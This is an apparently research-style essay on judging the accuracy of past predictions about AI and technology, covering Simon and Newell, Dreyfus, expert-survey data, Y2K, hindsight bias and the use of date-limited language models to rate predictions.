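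Scenarios are hard to score because a planner may describe three futures of which only one can happen. If a scorer counts each as a forecast, the planner can get at most 33 per cent right. This may partly explain the 31 per cent that Mullins found for games and scenarios. It is fair to score a scenario if its author gave it a probability or called it the most likely, or if its condition later came true. For example, a scorer can mark "if oil doubles in price, people will drive less" once the price has doubled.

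Fiction needs a stricter rule than Arb's, which counted an imagined hormone treatment among Clarke's predictions. Armstrong and colleagues treat characters' reactions as a claim about how real people would react, but they do not treat the story itself as a prediction. For example, Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* includes conversations with Molly, a woman living through the coming century. They extract from her story the claim that people will see feelings in machines even if the machines are not like humans. A scorer can check that claim without deciding whether Kurzweil meant the rest of Molly's life as a forecast.

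### Taking a prediction apart

Armstrong and colleagues also propose a way to work out what a prediction claims. The scorer first decides which of four types it is: a date for some achievement, a scenario (what would follow under certain conditions), a plan (a claim that a course of action would succeed), or a general claim about the field, such as that AI is impossible. The scorer then notes what the prediction is based on, which may be a causal model, a trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument or someone's judgement.

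Next, the scorer looks for unstated assumptions. People who expect AI to arrive when computers match the brain's processing power, for example, often assume that hard work is enough without any new ideas. To test a trend, Armstrong and colleagues imagine that history had gone slightly differently. Hanson used the dates of past transformations, such as farming and industry, to estimate when the next would come. If less coal in Europe could have delayed industry, his pattern depends on accidents. Moore's law passes this test more easily, because few small changes to history would have stopped computers improving.

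Finally, the scorer extracts a claim that events could contradict. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible, because any consistent formal system of a certain complexity has a true statement that nobody can prove within it. Armstrong and colleagues reduce this to the claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. The smaller claim is easier to test and much more likely to be true, but Lucas did not make it. Armstrong and colleagues warn scorers not to weaken arguments they dislike or strengthen those they like, and their own example shows how easily a scorer can change the content of a claim. A study should therefore keep the original claim in its data and mark the extracted one separately.

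The method is useful for the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. The proposal was both a plan based on expert judgement and a request for money from the Rockefeller Foundation. According to Armstrong and colleagues, its organisers assumed that they could put everything they understood informally about a concept into a formal model. The organisers wrote only that ten men could make "a significant advance" on one or more problems in one summer, though people often remember the proposal as a promise to solve AI in that time. Armstrong and colleagues judge the predictions very wrong because every task proved much harder than the organisers had suggested. That judgement is fair for the proposal as a whole, but the claim about "a significant advance" is too vague to be proved wrong.

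### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the text of a speech that Herbert Simon gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. He wrote it with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of AI, and in it they made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction | Position after ten years | Later |
|---|---|---|
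| "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it | False | The computer Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A digital computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | False by most standards | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, but a person had posed it |
| A computer will write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | Unclear, since they did not say which critics | Still depends on the critics |
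| "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of qualitative statements about programs | False for most theories | Many psychologists came to describe thinking as information processing |

The prediction about chess is the clearest miss. According to AGIRecord, a website that collects failed predictions about AI, the strongest programs of 1968 were well below master level. A computer took 40 years to become good enough, and Simon and Newell had allowed ten. Simon also said that machines could already think, learn and create. He predicted that they would match the range of the human mind in "a visible future", but he gave no date, so nobody can show that this prediction was wrong.

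The occasion suggests that Simon and Newell wanted to persuade. They were telling operations researchers that this kind of programming would be the next advance in their field. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that he thought it "irresponsible" to use words such as "think" about machines without carefully defining them. He also offered would-be prophets the mock advice "Never make negative predictions" (Bellman, 1958, *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*).

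In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell gave a point-by-point answer to the charge that they had been "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". They could have said that they were only entertaining the diners, but they did not. A scorer should therefore treat the four predictions as forecasts. The predictions may have been so bold because Simon and Newell wanted to persuade, but a missed date should still count as a miss.

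Later memories of the speech are less reliable. A recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page dates the chess prediction to 1956, in Simon's inaugural address as the society's president. The published paper gives a different year and occasion.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon also wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". People usually date this prediction to 1965, when he included it in a book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980.

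Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep many jobs. Simon expected them to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

The context shows that Simon did not expect people to have nothing to do, but it is a weaker defense of his technical claim. Because comparative advantage exists even if one side is better at everything, Simon could consistently believe that machines would be capable of every job and that people would still do some of them. No machine had that capability by 1980 or 1985, so the prediction failed.

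### How many researchers shared the optimism

Muehlhauser read histories of AI and traced famous quotations to their sources. He puts the peak of excitement about AI between 1956 and 1973, but thinks people often exaggerate how strong it was. Some of the excitement is well documented. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosive advance in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

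A bolder statement attributed to Minsky should not count against him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot Shakey could travel about the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. A scorer who doesn't check the source would count a large error against Minsky for a prediction the reporter may have made up to improve the story.

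The earliest known survey dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near artificial intelligence said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent expected them within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent after more than 50 years. Strong optimists were therefore a minority by then, though some respondents may have grown more cautious since the 1960s.

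Published predictions probably make the field look more hopeful than it was. Most early papers did not mention a timescale, and Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have had less reason to write about one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did write about one in 1963, describing the problem of machines smarter than people as "a long way in the future". At a panel in 1961, Minsky and his colleague John McCarthy tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to expect more of computers. Pierce seems to have taken their claims as entertainment, replying that it is "good clean fun" to talk about future things that nobody can prove will not happen.

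A second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, mostly concerned expert systems, programs that imitate specialists' decisions in narrow fields. Anyone who scored that period's slogans as forecasts of human-level AI would be testing a claim that few people had made.

### What Dreyfus predicted

Hubert Dreyfus's aims are easier to establish. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation recruited him as a philosophical consultant to evaluate its AI research, which Newell and Simon led. His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared the field to alchemy, so he was trying to persuade as well as evaluate. He argued that existing methods left out three human abilities: using information at the edge of awareness, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and thought that programmers could handle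 only two of them.

| Claim | Did Dreyfus make it in 1965? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about AI will fade as researchers meet unexpected difficulties | Yes | True within about ten years |
| Programs that follow explicit rules cannot handle context and ambiguity as people do | Yes, though he often wrote "digital computer" | Largely true |
| Progress in two of the four areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort" | Yes | False of hardware, arguably true of programming methods |
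| No computer will ever play good chess | Not in those words. He wrote that no program yet played even amateur chess | A program beat Dreyfus himself in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Today's language models will have the faults they have | No | Later admirers gave him the credit |

The third claim gets opposite verdicts on two reasonable readings. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, lists four fields in which Dreyfus saw stagnation: game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Wollowski judges that by May 2024 neural networks outperformed people in all but problem solving. Those networks run on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong if he meant the hardware. Muehlhauser thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one that follows explicit symbolic rules. Neural networks learn from examples instead, so on that reading Dreyfus did well. But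 Dreyfus also wrote that the only existing prototype of the new computer was the human brain, which suggests that he did mean hardware, so a scorer should report both verdicts.

The most detailed reply to Dreyfus came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked the claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. He was right, since robots were playing by the 1980s. Papert also attacked Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess, and defended Simon against what he called defamatory charges. He reported being told that this defense was irrelevant because other people really had made false claims about AI. Refuting Dreyfus on Simon or ping-pong would not show that the field was making good progress.

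Dreyfus later said he had never called AI's goals impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this, because in 1965 he had written that "the boundary may be near". They still consider much of his analysis astonishingly prescient, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right for roughly the right reasons. In 2014 Muehlhauser had judged that opinion was moving against Dreyfus, but that judgment was about whether machines could ever match people, not whether 1960s methods would get them there.

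The two reviews disagree about whether readers in 1965 should have believed Dreyfus. Armstrong and colleagues think readers had good reason not to, since he was an outsider contradicting the experts. Muehlhauser guesses that he himself would have found Dreyfus's report compelling. He thinks he might have shared the optimists' excitement after fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent with them, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours.

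Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes how people have recently begun citing Dreyfus as the man who predicted in 1965 the difficulties AI has today. His arguments may apply to language models, but he was writing about very different programs, so a scorer should not count them as a successful prediction.

### Always twenty years away

Researchers working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from other people's. Of the 62 experts, 21 (34 per cent) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

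The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so some people, including Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then supplied new figures:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
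|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found median predicted dates of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, counting only predictions made since 2000, though the groups are small. AGI researchers may know more, or optimists may be more likely to enter that field. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, accepted the correction but still concluded that experts predict AI's arrival badly. He pointed out that they disagree widely, that many of their dates have passed, and that psychologists would not expect people to develop skill at such a task.

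The data had other faults. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* has only 65 predictions once duplicates, survey summaries and some entries collected in a biased way are removed. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Armstrong and Sotala mention a common explanation for why predictors so often put AI about 20 years away. That date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the predictor wrong in mid-career. This is possible, but honest researchers could give the same answer. If AI depends on a breakthrough with a 3.4 per cent chance of happening each year, it has a 50 per cent chance of happening within 20 years, whether the starting year is 1960 or 2010. After decades without the breakthrough,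 however, those researchers should have lowered the yearly chance and given later dates.

Comparing public statements with surveys is a better test of whether aims matter. AI Impacts did this for similar groups and found that around half the surveys gave dates about a decade later than the public statements, while the rest roughly agreed with them. People may exaggerate in public, or those who expect AI soon may be more eager to speak. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because the surveys and the statements mostly came from different people.

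### Warnings that people heed

A successful warning can make itself look false. Many twentieth-century programs stored the year as two digits, so in 2000 a computer might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate an age or a debt. Engineers warned of widespread failures, and some commentators expected blackouts and food shortages. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. (A denial can defeat itself too, as Rutherford's did if it provoked Szilard.)

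The quiet New Year is almost no evidence about whether the danger was real. The chance of so few failures might have been 90 per cent if the danger was real and the repairs were good, compared with close to 100 per cent if it was a false alarm. That favours the sceptics by log₂(1 / 0.9), or about 0.15 bits.

Systems that nobody repaired are much more informative. The chance that they would run smoothly might have been 20 per cent if the danger was real and 95 per cent if it was not. Smooth running would then provide 2.2 bits of evidence for the sceptics' view. Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy, which started late and spent relatively little but had few serious failures. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker than it seems, because those countries could use software that suppliers had already repaired for other customers, and people may have neglected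 mainly the systems that mattered least. Some unrepaired systems did fail. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The best evidence of what would have happened without the Y2K repairs comes from tests that engineers could run beforehand. They could copy an unrepaired program, set the clock to 2000 and watch what happened. Such tests could confirm that particular programs would fail, but not that the failures would spread and cause food shortages, so a scorer should treat that as a separate, untested claim.

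Researchers can't run such a test for most warnings, but they can still check whether the warner described the mechanism in advance, whether places that responded late or weakly suffered more, and whether the danger was receding before anyone acted. The amount people spent is poor evidence that the danger was real, because people also spend on false alarms. The warner's wording matters too. Ehrlich wrote that the mass starvation he forecast in 1968 would happen "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so he can't claim that people prevented it by listening to him.

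Some warnings go unheeded and come true. In 1984 the researcher Drew McDermott urged his colleagues to restrain their claims so that disappointment would not cause an "AI Winter". The market for expert systems collapsed a few years later. A study that scores only unheeded warnings may underrate people who give warnings, because others probably act on the most convincing warnings.

### A rule for coding aims

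As with signs of effort, coders should record aims before anyone resolves the claims, and only from documents published before the outcome.

1. Note the title, publisher, occasion and audience, along with any purpose that the author states. Ignore memoirs and later interviews.
2. Record every aim for which there is evidence. A date or probability is evidence of accuracy, a harm with a way to avoid it of warning, and a reply to opponents of persuasion. A request for money points to fund-raising, a fictional setting to entertainment, and a set of alternative futures to exploring possibilities. If there is no such evidence, write "unknown".
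3. Score every dated, unconditional claim as a forecast, whatever its aim. If the author made it in fiction or as one of several possibilities, score it only if the author also said that it was likely.
4. If a warning depended on people doing nothing and they acted, mark it untested. Change this only if tests or similar unprotected cases show what would have happened.
5. Report hit rates for each aim separately, as well as for the whole sample.

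Under this rule, the coder records both accuracy and persuasion for Simon and Newell's speech and counts the chess prediction as a miss. The coder leaves the *Life* quotation out of Minsky's record because its only source is unreliable. For Dreyfus's report, the coder records "persuasion" and ignores both his later denial and his admirers' later praise.

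## How knowing the outcome distorts the test

Coders who ignore memoirs and later praise still know how the debate turned out. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable to people who know it, and it can affect every judgement in a study of past debates, even when the coders are careful and have no stake in the result.

### Fischhoff's war in Nepal

The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), first published in 1975. Fischhoff needed an event that students could reason about without knowing how it ended, so he used a 150-word passage about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to the passage, the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but fought bravely on ground that suited their raids, and British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

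One group of 20 students read only this passage. Four other groups of 20 also read a sentence saying how the war had ended. Each of these four groups got a different ending, so three of the endings were false. Fischhoff asked all the students how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage.

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
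| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

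The ending also changed which facts seemed important. In one version, students rated the relevance of each sentence on a seven-point scale. The sentence about British officers learning caution averaged 5.78 among those who read that the British had won, 4.28 among those who read no ending, and 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

Part of the shift in probability could be reasonable, since a British victory is some evidence that the British were stronger than the passage suggested. Fischhoff's second experiment ruled out this justification by giving students the endings but telling them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The correct answers were therefore those of the students who had not been given an ending. Students told the outcome still rated it 9.2 points more probable on average, which was not significantly less than the original 10.8.

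In a third experiment, students guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered. Those who had read an ending gave guesses for the reported outcome that were 8.7 points higher than those of students who had not. A researcher who rates how obvious a prediction was to people in 1964 has the same task as these students.

The second experiment gave uneven results. Students who tried to ignore a British victory put its chance at 29.8 per cent, almost the same as the comparison group's 29.4 per cent. Most of the average effect came from the other three events. Fischhoff could see no reason for the difference except sampling error.

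### How large the bias is

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If judgements follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome therefore gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. It converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, close to the 2004 figure.

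Guilbault and colleagues found a larger hindsight bias for almanac questions, which test general knowledge, than for real events. Old debates concern real events, so the bias in a study of them may be smaller than the average across the studies reviewed. But studies that tried to reduce the bias had effects no smaller than the others, so researchers can't rely on a warning to markers to reduce it.

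Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. FORRT's online replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists both studies and a third attempt, from 2024, which also failed. The two failures may not be independent, because both also examined depressive symptoms and report their main result in almost the same words.

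The bias is hard to doubt because the average draws on so many studies. Its size in a particular task is much less certain, so researchers should measure it among the markers in their own study.

### From the archive to the score

Hindsight affects a study before anyone scores a claim. Debates with famous outcomes are easier to find, and knowing the outcome affects which sentences a reader notices. In 1964 Asimov wrote that people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and photographs. A reader with a smartphone recognises this as a prediction. The same reader may pass over a sentence about something that never existed, taking it for decoration. If that happens often, the sample will contain too high a share of correct predictions.

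Vague words give the marker more freedom to choose a verdict. Muehlhauser's survey, published by Open Philanthropy, includes a 1983 forecast that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for "a significant number of farms" by 2000. Suppose a country had two million farms in 2000 and 3 per cent were of this kind. A marker who knows the figure can call 3 per cent insignificant and record a hit, or call 60,000 farms significant and record a miss. Defining "significant" before looking up the figure prevents the marker from fitting the definition to a preferred verdict.

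Difficulty ratings are probably the most vulnerable to hindsight, because they depend on how likely a claim seemed before anyone knew the answer. Arb's raters scored difficulty from 1 to 5 (hardest) decades after the predictions were made, when a correct claim could look obvious because it had come true.

Karnofsky concedes that difficulty is hard to assess systematically. One prediction was in the hardest group when he first drafted his article and was later rescored to 3, though he thought it more impressive than any prediction still rated 4. He also dismissed some of Heinlein's correct predictions as very obvious, such as that there would be no time travel. But Heinlein also predicted that humanity would not die out and that war would not end, and Karnofsky guessed that many people at the time would have disagreed. Raters today know that humanity survived to 2000, so they cannot treat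 its survival as an open question.

Raters can also make the opposite mistake and call a lucky detail prescient because it turned out to be right. Fischhoff's results suggest that raters more often underrate how hard it was to make a correct claim, but nobody appears to have tested this on Arb's predictions.

### One claim, rated three ways

Suppose that someone in 1964 predicted that most homes would have a certain device by 1990, and that well-informed readers at the time would have given this a 15 per cent chance. Let a claim's difficulty rating be 1 if its chance is above 80 per cent, 2 for 50 to 80 per cent, 3 for 25 to 50 per cent, 4 for 10 to 25 per cent, and 5 for anything lower. Suppose also that knowing the outcome doubles the odds people assign to it, as in Fischhoff's first experiment.

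| What the rater knows | Chance the rater thinks the claim had | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the outcome | 15% | 4 |
| The claim came true | 26% | 3 |
| The claim failed | 8% | 5 |

If the claim came true, its odds double from 15:85 to 30:85, which raises its probability from 15 to 26 per cent. If it failed, the odds against it double, which lowers its probability to 8 per cent.

Suppose the same person made ten such claims and four came true, which is much better than readers would have expected. A simple difficulty-weighted score divides the difficulty points of the correct claims by the points of all the claims. Raters who do not know the outcomes give each claim 4 points, so the score is 16 out of 40, or 40 per cent. Raters who know the outcomes give the four hits 3 points each and the six misses 5 points each, so the score is 12 out of 42, or 29 per cent.

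The effect is worse if the researcher looks only at hard claims, meaning those rated 4 or 5. Raters who do not know the outcomes rate all ten claims as hard, and four of the ten are hits. Raters who know the outcomes rate all four hits below 4, which leaves six hard claims with no hits, so a predictor who beat expectations seems unable to get hard claims right.

Fischhoff found smaller shifts for outcomes that people had expected, so the failed claims might stay at 4. The weighted score would then be 12 out of 36, or 33 per cent, and the hit rate for hard claims would still be zero. In a real study, many claims would lie further from the boundaries between ratings, so their ratings would not change. Even so, such shifts could explain some of Heinlein's poor record on difficult predictions, one correct out of 17. Measuring how much would require a second set of ratings from people who did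 not know the outcomes.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

Researchers can preregister their rules by publishing them, with a date, before any marking begins. This stops them from quietly changing a definition after seeing the score, but they can still choose a convenient definition at the start because they already know what happened in the twentieth century. A researcher who counts a technology as "in use" when 10 per cent of households own it may have a good idea which inventions will qualify. Registering two or three thresholds and reporting the result for each reduces this problem. Preregistration also does not change how obvious a correct claim seems to a rater.

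Another remedy is to have people who don't know the outcomes extract the claims and rate their difficulty. Fischhoff could find such people because hardly any student in Israel knew how a war in Nepal had ended. A researcher could likewise use obscure technologies, such as rival methods of refining a metal, but these would be less relevant to a study of transformative change. The technologies that matter most to such a study, such as aircraft and computers, are the hardest to use this way because everyone knows what became of them.

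Hiding a single outcome may not be enough either. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß et al., 2023) found that people misremembered their earlier estimates even when they had learned the true values only of other objects in the same domain. A rater who has never heard of a particular engine may still judge it by what became of other engines.

Researchers can also give half the raters each claim and the other half its negation, as a reader of Armstrong's results suggested, without saying which one the author wrote, so that an admirer of Heinlein can't favour him. But raters who know the outcome still know which statement is true, and they can tell which version of a detailed claim is the original. Hardly anyone would write "there will be no lunar mine with a thousand workers by 2000" except to deny somebody else's prediction. Debates help here because the other side often wrote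 the denial, so researchers don't have to invent one.

For obscure claims, a researcher could use false endings, as Fischhoff did. Half the raters would read that a claim came true and half that it failed, and the gap between their difficulty ratings would measure the group's bias. Raters should learn the truth afterwards. The researcher could use the gap to correct the same people's ratings of famous claims, although the bias may differ when raters have known the outcome all their lives.

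Documents from the time can partly replace the raters' impressions. The researcher might search a fixed list of journals from the five years before a prediction and count how many writers already expected the same thing. This works well for widely discussed claims, but a claim that nobody mentioned may have been too strange to consider or too obvious to print. Someone still has to decide which passages are relevant, and Fischhoff's students judged relevance differently once they knew the outcome. The researcher should therefore preregister the search terms and the rule for counting a passage.

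### Giving the marking to a language model

A language model can read and mark a text in minutes. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (Spicer, 2025) tested whether this could replace some of Arb's manual work. Spicer, who works at the forecasting organisation Sage, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, one article that Asimov had written for the *Toronto Star*. He asked them to extract predictions related to technology and mark each one 2, 1 or 0, as Arb had done.

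GPT-4o extracted from 6 to 17 predictions from the same article, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. The newer o1 varied less, extracting 12 to 17. In a run that Spicer considered representative, Arb extracted 14 predictions and the model extracted 15. Ten predictions matched, and seven of those had the same mark.

The model missed four of Arb's predictions. Two were about birth rates, which it may have treated as unrelated to technology. The other two were about a space station and a return to the Moon "in force", and Spicer suspects the model had merged them with similar predictions. Merging predictions changes the hit rate.

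Seven matches out of ten is promising, but the sample is so small that the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the model's marks, which were generally harsher, closer to Arb's. A fair test would apply the final instructions to articles that were not used to adjust them.

Agreement with Arb would not remove hindsight bias, because Arb's markers knew the outcomes and the model's training text covered the decades after Asimov wrote. That text may also have included Arb's published marks. Spicer did not try to rate difficulty, which he expected to be trickier. Automation could also save only limited time, because collecting the texts, which Spicer did not automate, took five of Arb's roughly eight weeks.

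### When a model already knows the answer

Telling a language model to ignore what happened later works about as badly as it did with Fischhoff's students. The benchmark *ExAnte* (2025) tests whether models can answer using only what was known by a given date. When GPT-4o was asked to assume it was 1 July 2016 and list that year's notable papers on recognising objects in images, it included two that appeared only in December. It also gave the exact date the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground in 2012, although the question set an earlier cut-off.

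Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a test includes information from after its cutoff date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) reviews several examples from economics and finance. Sarkar and Vafa found that models could predict election winners from biographies of the candidates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models recalled economic figures even when told to respect a historical boundary. Gao and colleagues gave models only a company's name, its stock-market symbol and a date. The models were far less likely to give an answer other than "unknown" if the date fell after their training ended.

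Leakage does not always improve a forecast. Glasserman and Lin removed company names from news headlines and found that a model's trading results improved, even for years that its training had covered. The names seem to have distracted the model more than its memory helped it. *Reading or Remembering?* used a model to estimate the current state of the economy from central-bank text. A separate probe detected that the model remembered later events, but this memory did not measurably improve its accuracy. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of leakage in each study.

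Even a little leakage of the answers can decide a close comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews papers that claim language models forecast as well as the best human forecasters. These papers used questions whose answers were already known, and many of them report leakage. In one result, based on 177 questions, the model's Brier score was 0.0999 and a crowd of people scored 0.0952, where lower is better. A statistical adjustment to the model's probabilities then improved its score to 0.0934, better than the crowd's.

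The model's lead of 0.0018 adds up to 0.32 over all 177 questions. A forecaster who gives a 43 per cent chance to what actually happens adds slightly more than that to the total with a single answer. If leakage raised the model's forecast of the actual outcome from 43 to 100 per cent on just one question, that would account for the whole lead.

### Readers who stop in 1913

A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date, so that it has no later knowledge to ignore. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, TypewriterLM, trained on English text published between 1700 and 1913. The training text contains 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and comes almost entirely from books in Harvard's library.

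To keep out later knowledge, the team used automatic filters to remove library stamps, donors' notes and web addresses from scans of old books. Models are usually taught to answer questions with examples written by modern people or modern models. The team instead built nearly every example answer from the words of a historical passage, allowing only a short list of extra words such as "the" and "this".

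Luo and colleagues then tested several such models on events from Wikipedia's timelines. An answer counted as correct if it gave accurate information about the event that was not in the question. Correct answers about events before the cut-off show knowledge of the period, and correct answers about later events show leakage.

| Model | Text ends in | Earlier events explained | Later events explained |
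|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

(The figures for TypewriterLM are for the version with the larger set of training examples for answering questions.)

The low leakage figures may understate how much the training text covered later events, because the models with the least leakage also do poorly on events from their own period. TypewriterLM could explain only about a fifth of the earlier events. If it can explain the same share of leaked events, its training text may have covered about 3 per cent of the later ones (0.6 divided by 20.3). The same calculation gives about 1.7 per cent for Talkie-1930. These estimates are rough because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than one from the period itself.

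Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to series that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. The catalogue gave each series' starting year, so later volumes passed the filter. Talkie-1930 could also produce the name of the American president of 1936. A researcher using such a model on an old debate should therefore first test it with direct questions about what happened, and set aside any claim for which it produces the correct outcome.

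Such a model could help rate the difficulty of a prediction. Luo and colleagues measured how improbable a description of an event was under each model, in bits per byte of text. For the models trained on old text, this measure began to rise around the cut-off and stayed higher for later events, while for a modern model it remained roughly level. For example, a researcher could give TypewriterLM a 1912 claim that aeroplanes would soon carry passengers across the Atlantic, along with the claim's denial, and compare the two scores.

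The wording of a claim would have to match its period. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in the prose of about 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 per cent. If the researcher paraphrased a claim in modern English, the model might assign it a low probability only because of its style.

These models also have poor comprehension. TypewriterLM answered 43 per cent of easy multiple-choice school science questions correctly, compared with 77 per cent for Qwen3-4B. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its own date-limited models as a conservative lower bound on what was predictable. Difficulty ratings from such models need the same caution, because a low probability may mean either that a claim was hard to predict or that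 the model understood too little. If the model gives a claim a high probability, an informed person of the time could very likely have predicted it.

The available cut-off dates do not yet suit the debates that matter most here. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, also surveys other model families. Ranke-4B has cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, ChronoGPT has one for every year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT's twelve models end between 2011 and 2022. StoriesLM reaches 1963, but its models analyse text and do not write answers. None of these has a cut-off between 1964 and 1998, probably because most text from those years is still under copyright. Asimov's essay about 2014, Dreyfus's report on AI and Kurzweil's early predictions all date from that gap. A researcher could give them to a model with a 1963 cut-off, but its training text would contain too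 little about computers. The training text of a model with a 1999 cut-off would already include the outcomes of many of the predictions.

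## What forecasts recorded in advance show

Someone who scores an old debate has to work out what the debaters meant, how sure they were and how hard they had thought, while already knowing who was right. Most of these problems disappear if forecasters put probabilities on fixed questions and the organiser decides beforehand how to score the answers. Few such records include forecasts that look ten years ahead, but they help check retrospective results, such as Wise's finding that specialists are no more accurate than other people.

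### Expert Political Judgment

Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the best-known study of this kind. Each expert made forecasts about four countries, two in their own field and two outside it, so Tetlock could compare specialists with non-specialists. One typical question, as Muehlhauser paraphrases it, was whether a country's economic growth over the next five years would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Another was whether those holding a parliamentary majority would lose, keep or strengthen it two elections later.

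*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects the common reading of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* as proof that experts predict no better than chance. The experts beat random guessing, but in their own fields they struggled to do better than experts from other fields. They also had trouble beating a rule that extrapolated from the base rates of changes in leadership, policy and economic indicators.

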